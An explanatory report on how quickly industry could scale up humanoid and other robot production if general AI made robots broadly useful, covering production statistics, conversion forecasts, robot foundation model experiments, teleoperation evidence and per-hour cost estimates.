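# Robot demand after general AI, and how fast industry could convert to making robots

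## What the question is and what robots are today

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how quickly industry could build robots if AI software let robots do most of the manual jobs people do now, from unloading lorries to wiring a house. The question is how many robots would exist one, three and ten years after such software arrived. A company could copy the software onto a million robots overnight, but someone would have to build the robots first. Most of these discussions are about human-shaped robots, and estimates of how many the world built in 2025 range from 13,000 to a little over 20,000.

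General AI (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) here means AI that can do most of the thinking work people do, including planning physical tasks and controlling a body to carry them out. Whether it would make robots broadly useful is an open question. If it did, the number of robots would depend on how many buyers wanted at the price, and on how fast factories, suppliers and workers that now make other things could switch to making robots.

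### Where the question came from

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about AI-run economies for some twenty years, set out an early version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He argued that once AI had overtaken people at research, it could operate existing robots very well, but there would be few to operate. Manufacturers make hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, compared with more than 60 million cars. He therefore suggested "converting that production capacity over towards robot production", as American industry converted to war production in the Second World War. If the car industry made the same mass of robots as it now makes of cars, he said, "that's enough for a billion human size robots a year". Until the robots were built, people would do the physical work, with AI coaching them through each movement over phones and headsets.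 After that, he expected the number of robots to double within months.

A billion robots a year is roughly 60,000 times the number of human-shaped robots made in 2025. Shulman estimated the billion by weight, which is a crude measure because a kilogram of gearbox is much harder to make than a kilogram of car door. He granted that high-end robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but thought savings on skilled labour would help make up the difference.

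A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he said, "Robotics is heavily limited now by the lack of smart, efficient robot controllers." Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* whether humanoid robots are of so little use today because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She leaned towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. If bodies are the main problem, better software alone will not cause a surge in demand for robots, and how fast factories could convert to making them hardly matters.

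Others then quantified the idea. Benjamin Todd's notes, *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), estimated that converted car plants could make a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), a Forethought research note on factories where robots build more robots, tentatively estimated that the first doubling would take about a year. The most detailed treatment is Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. It used counts of factories and parts to estimate that production could reach 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand takes off.

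### Kinds of robot

The robotics industry's standard definition of a robot, which the Georgetown research centre CSET quoted in comments to the US government, is "an actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes with a degree of autonomy" that moves within its environment to perform a task. This is broad enough to include both a self-navigating vacuum cleaner and a two-tonne welding arm.

Robotic arms are the oldest large category. They are usually fixed to a factory floor and weld, lift or place parts, mainly for carmakers and electronics firms. Wheeled robots are mostly household vacuum cleaners, but they also include lawn mowers and the carts that move goods around warehouses. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled base, and it might do much indoor work as well as a legged robot. Drones fly, and quadrupeds walk on four legs and are used for inspection, security and surveillance.

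A humanoid is a robot with a torso, two arms and a head, on legs or, by some counts, on wheels. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which keeps the industry's statistics, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and can operate autonomously in places designed for people, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. Legs are not required. The human shape is useful because stairs, door handles, tools and assembly lines already fit it. Forethought expects many early general-purpose robots to be humanoid for that reason, and later ones to move away from the human form as firms redesign the equipment around them. The robots that people eventually buy in bulk may therefore not be humanoids.

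Robots also differ in what controls them. An ordinary industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It is currently the closest thing to the general controller in Shulman's argument. The humanoids now at work do not yet have such a controller. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes most current uses as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility, an American humanoid maker, has shown high reliability in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work.

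### The anatomy of a humanoid

Most of the hard-to-manufacture parts of a humanoid are in its joints. An actuator, the unit that moves a joint, usually consists of a motor, a reducer, bearings and a sensor. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force (torque). The reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque, so that a motor small enough to fit in a knee can lift a leg. According to Denain and Rivière, a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design.

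Reducers come in three main types. A planetary reducer has small gears that circle a central one, and is used in joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs. A cycloidal reducer has a disc that wobbles around inside a ring of pins, and is common in elbows. A strain wave reducer flexes a thin toothed cup against a rigid ring. It is very compact, which suits wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière's parts list for a fairly basic humanoid includes six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and their supply figures imply about twelve strain wave reducers.

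Some joints work more like a muscle. The motor turns a screw, which pushes a rod in or out. The best screws for heavy loads, planetary roller screws, are another precision part. Many times a second, encoders measure the angle of each joint and torque sensors measure the force on it. Cameras supply vision, and tiny motion sensors like those in phones help with balance. The robot also has a battery and an onboard computer. Todd uses figures of about 80 kg for weight and, for Tesla's Optimus humanoid, about 0.3 kilowatts for power draw, so an hour's work takes about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of charge.

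On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman called robot hands "probably the most scarce thing" and said that makers produce them in very small runs, partly because nobody has had the software to use them. A simple gripper needs very few moving parts. Denain and Rivière write that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and they estimate that if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. They doubt that such complex hands are necessary. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Any estimate of how many humanoids the world's parts suppliers could support therefore depends on the type of hand assumed.

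### How many robots the world made in 2025

Two measures of growth recur in this subject. A growth multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A plant that makes 10,000 robots one year and 25,000 the next has a multiplier of 2.5. Doubling time is how long output takes to double at its current growth rate, which for that plant is about nine months. A multiplier of *g* gives a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log *g* months.

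The production figures and doubling times below are Denain and Rivière's. The multipliers follow from them by the formula.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) | Growth multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
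| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |

Later figures roughly match the larger rows. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, gives more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, up 11% on the year before, with 59% of them in China. IFR also counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold.

These figures are for robots made per year, while the stock is the number that exist. The stock of industrial robot arms is much larger than a year's output, since the five million in the world's factories equal about eight years of production at the present rate. For humanoids, the stock is close to the latest year's output, because when output quadruples every year, three quarters of all the units ever made come from the latest year. Forethought uses "doubling time" for the stock of robots of every kind, and puts the most recent doubling at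 six years.

The humanoid row is the least certain. People in the industry don't clearly distinguish capacity (what a plant could make), production (what it made), shipments (what left for buyers) and deployment (what is doing work), though the figures differ widely. Agility's RoboFab plant has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year but was making perhaps 150 to 500 when Denain and Rivière wrote. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts world production in 2025 at more than 20,000, while Denain and Rivière put it at 16,000. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000 shipped, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026), and its rival Omdia counted about 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*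 (2026). IFR counts only about 7,000 because it includes only machines taller than 140 cm and leaves out those sold for research or entertainment. Counts also differ in whether they include small educational models.

Interact Analysis found only about a tenth of the year's production in real-world use, which would be some 2,000 robots. Even IFR's narrow figure probably overstates how many humanoids are at work. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies gathering data to train AI models. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing them in single or double digits per plant.

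This is the main reason the six-month doubling time is a weak guide to the future. A laboratory that buys three humanoids to study walking will not go on to order three thousand, and its purchase is poor evidence of what a warehouse would order. Growth is also easier from a tiny base, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand takes far less new factory space and far fewer new suppliers than going from half a million to a million. Estimates of the growth rate also differ. Interact Analysis's tenfold rise in one year implies a doubling time of under four months, while IDC's 508% rise implies one of between four and five. If the six-month trend continued to 2031, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière give this figure but call it much more speculative than their other extrapolations.

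They do not dismiss the trend, though. Humanoids have grown faster than many products at a similar stage, with little investment in automated production lines, so manufacturing could become cheaper and faster if humanoids ever do enough useful work to bring in orders. In their own projection, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. Quadrupeds are a better benchmark. Their output has grown from a few thousand to 81,000 because customers have work for them, while Chinese makers have cut prices to about $1,600 for an entry-level model, more than 90% below the prices of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics.

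### What a sudden change would involve

All of those trends involve robots improving gradually. The scenario at the start of this report is instead a demand shock, which is a sudden, large and lasting rise in how much of a product buyers want. For example, orders for humanoids might jump from 20,000 a year to 20 million and stay there. The rise has to last because companies would have little reason to build a factory for one quarter of high demand.

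Manufacturers can respond to a sudden change in demand by building new plants or by conversion, which means switching existing plants, suppliers and workers to a different product. For example, a car plant might shut for eight months and reopen making 100,000 robots a year. Its body shop and loading docks may be easy to reuse, but its suppliers of engine parts would need to make bigger changes before they could produce reducers.

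The cost of robots should follow a learning curve, falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Todd assumes 20%, the figure for solar energy and near the middle of the 5 to 40% range he found for other industries. At that rate, a $100,000 robot costs $80,000 after one doubling, $64,000 after two and about $10,700 after ten. But ten doublings is a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, so most of the saving comes only after someone has paid for many expensive robots.

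### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Shulman, Todd, Forethought and Epoch AI all make conditional forecasts. They estimate what would follow *if* robots became capable, and leave aside how likely that is. Most market forecasts are unconditional and give what the forecaster expects to happen. IFR forecasts installations of 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to The Business Times. Interact Analysis is much more cautious. It expects no commercial take-off until after 2032 and just over 700,000 humanoids shipped for real-world use by 2035.

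An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of estimate fit together. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that capable robots arrive in time to push production to 5 million a year by some date, and that otherwise it reaches 200,000. The average is 0.2 × 5 million + 0.8 × 200,000, or 1.16 million. A forecaster could publish that as an unconditional estimate while believing that the true number will almost certainly be far above or far below it. So Interact Analysis's figure for 2035 does not contradict Epoch AI's much higher one for 2030, because a person could accept both by thinking that capable robots are unlikely to come soon. Similarly, weak humanoid sales in 2025 are evidence about how useful the machines are now, but provide very little evidence about how fast factories could make them if that changed.

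The assumed conditions also differ, which partly explains why estimates range from a few million robots a year to a billion. Shulman assumes that superhuman AI manages every step of production. Forethought assumes today's physical technology plus cheap, abundant AI thinking. Todd's basic figures leave out help from AI, which he guesses could make the expansion two to ten times faster than history suggests. Denain and Rivière assume that the robots are capable but that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers still run the build-up, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots.

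## Experiments on whether better AI makes robots broadly useful

These conditional forecasts all assume that AI can make robots able to do most manual work. Researchers can test part of that assumption by connecting a general-purpose AI model to a robot and giving it tasks. By late 2026 such models had become good at simulated chores and at moving solid objects with real robots. They were still very slow, and they failed at tasks that need precise contact, such as pushing in a plug.

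### How a robot foundation model works

Engineers build most robot foundation models from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text from the web. This model can recognise a fridge and identify it as the place for milk, but it hasn't been trained to move a robot arm. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, which turns it into a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands sent to the joints.

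Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Four billion of them belong to Gemma3, a vision-language model from Google, and most of the rest to a smaller network that produces the movements. Training adjusts the parameters so as to raise, on average, the value of

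log P(*a* | *o*, *c*)

where *a* is the next run of movement commands, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, and *c* is the instruction and other context. In other words, the model learns to give a high probability to the movements in the recordings, given what the cameras saw and what the task was.

A VLA usually plans a short sequence of movements at a time. π0.7 produces a chunk of 50 commands, which covers one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then produces a new chunk from fresh images. This keeps the arm moving smoothly while the network computes, and lets the robot react to a slipping cup within about half a second.

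Much of the training data comes from slow, clumsy or failed attempts. People score the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and each recording is also labelled with its length. When the robot is working, engineers set the labels to top quality, no mistakes and a fast time. This lets the model learn from bad attempts without copying them.

A slower model plans longer jobs. Given the instruction "clean the kitchen", it picks the next step, such as opening the fridge door, and the VLA moves the arms. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this division of work as common in humanoids. A legged robot often has a third, even faster controller that keeps it upright.

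General AI would most easily serve as a robot's planner. Understanding an instruction, dividing a job into steps and noticing that a step has failed are thinking tasks, as are writing control code and building simulations for robots to practise in. But touch, fine control of force and hands that last a million grasps also depend on sensors, motors and materials. Better AI could help engineers design these, but a robot without pressure sensors in its fingers would still need them fitted.

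### General-purpose models in control

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. The researchers first ran it on 12 benchmarks, nearly all in simulation, with arms, humanoids, wheeled robots and many-fingered hands. Where recordings of successful attempts existed, Astra could study them beforehand and write itself notes and helper programs. On most benchmarks it could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave it time to notice mistakes and try again.

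With this help, Astra succeeded in over 95% of attempts on the easier manipulation benchmarks. On RoboDojo, which includes precise work with two arms, it succeeded in about 16% of attempts with neither aid, about 30% after studying recordings, and 81.9% with the extra steps as well.

These scores overstate how practical the system is, because the simulator pauses while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. A robot that needed that much computing time to put away a mug would be of little use, whatever the computing cost.

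The team then connected Astra to eight real robots. This time it had only a person's written notes about each robot, with no recordings. The notes covered details such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes good places to grip. Attempts normally had a one-hour limit, and a person judged the outcome.

| Task on real robots | Successes / attempts |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 / 18 |
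| Turning and walking a humanoid to a target | 3 / 3 |
| Picking up and dropping an object with a humanoid | 2 / 3 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 / 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 / 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 / 11 |

Some of these samples are tiny. The plug result doesn't rule out occasional success, since a robot that succeeded one time in five would fail eleven times in a row about 9% of the time. But the difference between plugs and rigid objects is far too large to be due to chance.

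Extra time had helped a lot in simulation but was much harder to use on real machines. Some attempts ended when an arm touched the table or hit something, triggering a safety stop. The finger joint of one robot hand stalled under load and reached 62 °C. A wheeled robot tried twice to collect flowers, and both attempts ended when its torso overheated. On a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour.

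In one task, Astra had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the flower couldn't see the vase's mouth. Astra failed when it had only one arm, but when it had two, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then put the flower in. This suggests what a general reasoner adds, because a model that only imitated recordings of human teleoperators would have had little to copy. Teleoperators rarely move an arm to get a better view, since they can usually see the scene with their own eyes.

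The team also put Astra in a simulated flat where time kept running. While cooking an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner shut off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. While putting away groceries, it left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes. These few informal runs suggest that high benchmark scores depend partly on the environment waiting for the AI to act, and on the AI having only one thing to attend to.

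Faster models would help, but a general model doesn't need to control every joint. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including successive versions of Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, with different kinds of control over simulated and real robots. Keeping a legged robot upright through direct control would take about 83 decisions a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulator between decisions. Even then, no model got a fallen humanoid to its feet. When the models directed a robot arm movement by movement, the best one finished 5.5% of the simulated kitchen tasks.

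The models did much better when they supervised a trained controller. For example, they could steer a robot dog through simple surroundings while a separate network controlled its legs. The benefit was less clear with robot arms. The strongest models helped with tasks that a VLA couldn't do alone. On tasks the VLA could already do, a supervising model lowered its success somewhat, though the newest models lowered it much less than earlier ones.

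Three months later, Astra's results on RoboDojo were more encouraging. The older Physical Intelligence model π0.5, after further training for the benchmark, succeeded in 6.9% of attempts alone. When Astra only set the goals and left the movements to π0.5, the success rate was 5.8%. It rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time and could change or reject them. In a similar arrangement where Astra had also studied recordings, it reached 54.2%. So a better planner improved the system a lot, but only when it checked the movements closely. The time this takes is much more of a problem in a real kitchen than in a paused simulation.

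### AI as a robotics engineer

General AI could also make robots more useful by doing the engineering, even if it never controlled one. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude made more progress and took about half as long as the other team.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the exercise with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Opus 4.7 got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but still had too little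 control to fetch it.

Engineers spend much of their time connecting sensors and writing detection programs before a robot does anything useful, so a nineteenfold time saving there is valuable even if the model drives the robot poorly. Some evidence suggests that AI can write the movement code too. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that CaP-Agent0, an AI system given only low-level building blocks, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. Unitree is developing a loop in which AI models write and test control code, with the results of each round used in the next.

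General AI can also speed up the work of building simulations. For the simulated flat with the charred egg, coding agents placed everyday objects at realistic sizes and people reviewed the results. If AI can build thousands of such homes cheaply, robots can practise in all of them. The limit is how accurately the simulator reproduces contact, liquids and cloth, which are the hardest things for robots to handle in real homes.

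### Trained robot models in unfamiliar places

Physical Intelligence's own models trade some of a general model's reasoning for speed and skill. Its π0.5, from 2025, worked in homes that were not in its training data. A later version, π\*0.6, was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a job many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This produced specialized models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

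In April 2026 Ai and colleagues found that a single model, π0.7, could match those specialists across all the tasks and was faster at laundry and boxes, partly because it had trained on recordings of the specialists' attempts. It also followed far more instructions correctly than the company's earlier models when given sequences of three to six in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. It often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data, and in 60 to 80% of attempts at new tasks or on robots that had never done the task before.

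It is hard to tell how new the tasks were. The company's main example was a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that air-fryer tasks succeeded 5% of the time without instructions on what to do, and 95% when a person guided the robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. The company concedes that it has too much data to say for certain which tasks are unseen, but argues that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills anyway.

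That reply is reasonable if the goal is to cook a sweet potato, but it is less reassuring for a forecast about most manual work, which includes many jobs with nothing similar in the data. Outsiders also can't easily compare companies' claims, because robotics has no widely accepted benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, has started a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks.

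Google DeepMind has concentrated on controlling the whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a bin on the lowest one. The same robot can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with five-fingered hands. The system's planner can manage jobs that last several minutes. A smaller version of the system can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates for these demonstrations and acknowledges that the robots need to move faster. The quick adaptation may be the most important result for a demand shock, since factories would be making many new designs and each would need software that worked on it.

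### The teleoperation argument

Teleoperation can be used to test Cotra's question about whether robots are limited by their hardware or their software. If a person can cook and clean by controlling cheap robot arms, the hardware must be good enough for those tasks, and the software is what prevents the robot from doing any part of those tasks alone.

There is good evidence for the first half of this. In 2024, students at Stanford University built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, from about $30,000 of parts. With a person controlling it, the robot could make coffee, vacuum, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry. In Project Fetch, a smaller example, Anthropic's staff could get the robot dog to nudge the ball home using a handheld controller, after some practice. So the dog's body could do the job, even though Claude and the novices' programs both failed at it.

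Ai and colleagues asked ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, to fold shirts using a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for folding. The model π0.7 had no folding data from those arms either. The experts succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80%. If skilled people fail about one time in five, a more intelligent model might not do much better without practice. Most adults can fold a shirt with their own hands almost every time, so the arms, the grippers and the view through the controls must account for much of the difference. With a week's practice, the experts would surely have improved, and the model might have too.

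The argument also provides little evidence about speed. If a person operating a robot remotely empties a dishwasher in half an hour, the robot's body can do the task. That might be fast enough for a household that is out all day, but a packing line has to keep up a set pace. A good AI driver would remove the part of the delay caused by the remote controls, but heavy arms and weak motors would still be slow.

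Teleoperators usually can't feel what the robot is holding, and any job they can do this way doesn't need touch. When they fail at a job, an AI with good sensors in the robot's fingers might still manage it, so their failure doesn't prove that the robot's body is inadequate.

Wear is a more serious omission. An afternoon's demonstration can't show whether a hand will last 5,000 hours, and the overheated finger and torso in Astra's tests suggest that some current hardware has trouble running for even an hour. A better controller would strain the motors less by making fewer repeated attempts, but it can't do much about a gear or tendon that wears out in normal use.

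The teleoperation argument is therefore strong for light work at a gentle pace, such as tidying, simple cooking and moving goods. For those jobs, better AI alone could greatly increase demand. The argument is weaker for fast or heavy factory work, where robots might also need better bodies and buyers might not want large numbers of the models already on sale.

### The dispute over data and touch

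Sceptics doubt that robots will improve as language models did, because very little robot training data exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap", based on the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Robot data has grown quickly. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements. That is about 11 years of data, roughly one nine-thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

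The comparison is crude, since an hour of reading and an hour of robot video contain very different things. It also counts only data from robots, while a VLA starts from a model already trained on web data, so it needs robot recordings to learn how to lift a kettle but not to learn what a kettle is.

Physical Intelligence's scaling experiments suggest that the variety of data matters as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without a random fifth of its robot data and another without the fifth that contained the most varied tasks. The second version did much worse on new tasks, though both had trained on the same amount of data. They also trained laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. The models kept improving as worse recordings were added if the recordings were labelled for speed and quality, but could get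 worse if they weren't. Companies can therefore use the flawed recordings that working robots produce, and if sales took off, those robots could collect far more data than any laboratory. A growing fleet would close part of Goldberg's data gap, but customers would have to buy the early robots first.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that robots won't learn dexterity from video, because human hands rely on a dense sense of touch that video doesn't record. If he's right, more video won't help much.

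The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected that robots would need some sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he found that its robots did both using vision alone, after training on video demonstrations. He explained that in this kind of training, a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times.

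Astra's failure with plugs is consistent with this, because Astra had no demonstrations to learn from, while Physical Intelligence's robots had many for keys, which are a similar problem. Vision seems to be enough for some contact tasks after specific practice, but robots can't yet work out such tasks on their own. If a few hundred demonstrations are enough, the practice might take days. That wouldn't be much of an obstacle to automating a job that millions of people do, but it would be a much bigger one for the work of plumbers and electricians, who meet a slightly different problem in every house.

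Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, largely agrees with the sceptics about the main difficulty. At a conference in August 2026, he said that a robot can seem close to grasping an object but can't correct the last small error without feedback from touch (Global Times, *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years*, 2026). He called this the biggest bottleneck in the field. Unitree's robots are also less efficient than human workers and need retraining from scratch for each new task.

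He defined the breakthrough as a robot that can do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, following only spoken or written instructions. He said it could come in two to three years if progress was fast, or five to ten if it was slow, according to CNBC's translation in Reporter.gr's *Τα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ μπορεί να απέχουν 10 χρόνια από τη «στιγμή ChatGPT»*. A year earlier he had estimated under five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, also reported his view that humanoids struggle to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

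By October Wang was more optimistic. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) gives his new estimate as one to three years, and China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) gives it as one to two years. His estimate changed too much in two months to be a precise forecast. Wang sells humanoids and had just listed Unitree on the stock market, so his admissions about what the robots can't do are better evidence than his dates.

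π0.7's 60 to 80% on unseen tasks looks close to Wang's threshold, but the two figures measure different things. Physical Intelligence chose tasks that suited its robots, while Wang means most of what someone might ask for in a strange house. His "80% of tasks" could also describe two very different machines. A robot that did four out of five chores reliably and refused the fifth would sell well. A robot that attempted every chore and failed at one in five would need constant watching.

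### From laboratory success to paid work

Some of these models already control machines doing commercial work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Another customer, Almond, has a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. Work on the model for this task took four days. Developers followed much the same procedure in every application. They collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next.

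This is faster than traditional robot programming, but it still needs skilled people for each new job. The company writes that "Real-world robotic applications are not easy", and that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company. It hopes a shared model will spare those companies from solving the whole problem from the beginning. Two weeks later, it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

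Humanoids do even less paid manual work. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of their deployments, according to Global Times. The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work by 2028, because of the robots' cost and their limited dexterity, adaptability and battery life.

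The experiments mostly measure the share of attempts that succeed, but an employer needs to know how long a robot works before someone has to step in. If a task takes *m* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, the average working time between failures is *m* / (1 − *p*). For a five-minute task, that is about 17 minutes at 70% success, 50 minutes at 90% and more than eight hours at 99%. If each failure takes five minutes to fix, one person could supervise about three robots at 70%, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% could therefore cut supervision labour by nine tenths.

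On these assumptions, even a robot that succeeds 90% of the time might pay for itself sorting parcels, since a dropped parcel takes seconds to pick up and a remote operator could do it. The same success rate would be useless for carrying hot soup around a care home. Long jobs are also much harder than short ones, because a robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a ten-step job only 35% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its own mistakes. Astra's gains from extra attempts suggest that general AI could help a great deal with mistakes a robot can undo. In the same tests, Astra stood a tipped cup back up and went on pouring, but the attempt had already failed because the liquid had spilled across the table.

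## Calculations of what a capable robot would cost and how many would be wanted

A robot that rarely needs human help costs less to supervise, but its owner must also pay for the machine, repairs, electricity and AI. Depending on the assumptions about these costs, a robot could do an hour of human work for less than $1 or more than $70.

### Todd's estimate of less than a dollar an hour

On Todd's learning curve, the cost of a humanoid falls from $100,000 to about $10,700 after ten doublings of production. He rounds this to $10,000, roughly the cost of making a car. If the robot works day and night for three years, or 26,280 hours, the hardware costs $0.38 an hour, which he rounds to $0.40.

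Todd sets maintenance at a third of the robot's price each year. Over three years that equals the price of a second robot, so hardware and maintenance together cost $0.76 an hour. Electricity adds $0.03. In early 2025 the AI would have cost far more than the machine, about $10 an hour, assuming it processed 180,000 tokens (the small pieces of text or image that a model handles) an hour using OpenAI's most expensive model of the time. He expected this cost to fall by two-thirds each year, to little more than a cent an hour after six years, which would bring the total to about $0.80 an hour.

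In his lower estimate, a humanoid might one day cost $1,000 because it contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, or $2,000 if precise joints stay hard to make. At $2,000, the total cost is about $0.20 an hour.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the learning rate, which Todd takes to be 20%. After ten doublings, a robot would cost about $60,000 at a rate of 5% and about $600 at a rate of 40%. Forethought collected similar evidence on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. It takes 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and 3 in the economy as a whole. The figure for the whole economy is close to Todd's 20% rate. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the number at 1 for robots but doesn't provide its raw data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy data on robots.

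Many of a humanoid's parts are also already made in such large numbers that building more humanoids would not make them much cheaper. A thousandfold increase in humanoid production would barely change the total number of cameras ever made, for example. Actuators are the main exception, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts them at 40 to 60% of the cost of parts. If only half of the cost of a $100,000 robot followed Todd's curve and the rest stayed the same, ten doublings would reduce the robot's total cost to about $55,000.

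Doubling 20,000 robots ten times gives about 20 million. On Todd's curve, they would cost about $320 billion in total, or an average of nearly $16,000 each. The early robots raise the average because they cost much more than the later ones.

### Robot prices and AI costs in late 2026

Prices have already fallen well below Todd's starting point. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, and that most commercial models from all makers cost between $20,000 and $120,000.

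Much of the fall in Unitree's prices came from selling smaller robots and accepting lower profits. Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots* says that Unitree's first full-size model was priced at 650,000 yuan (about $95,000), while the 99,000-yuan model that followed is about 1.3 metres tall and less powerful. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), the average cost of making a Unitree humanoid fell only 15%, from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 by the third quarter of 2025. World production was doubling every six months during that period, and four doublings at Todd's rate would have cut the cost by 59%.

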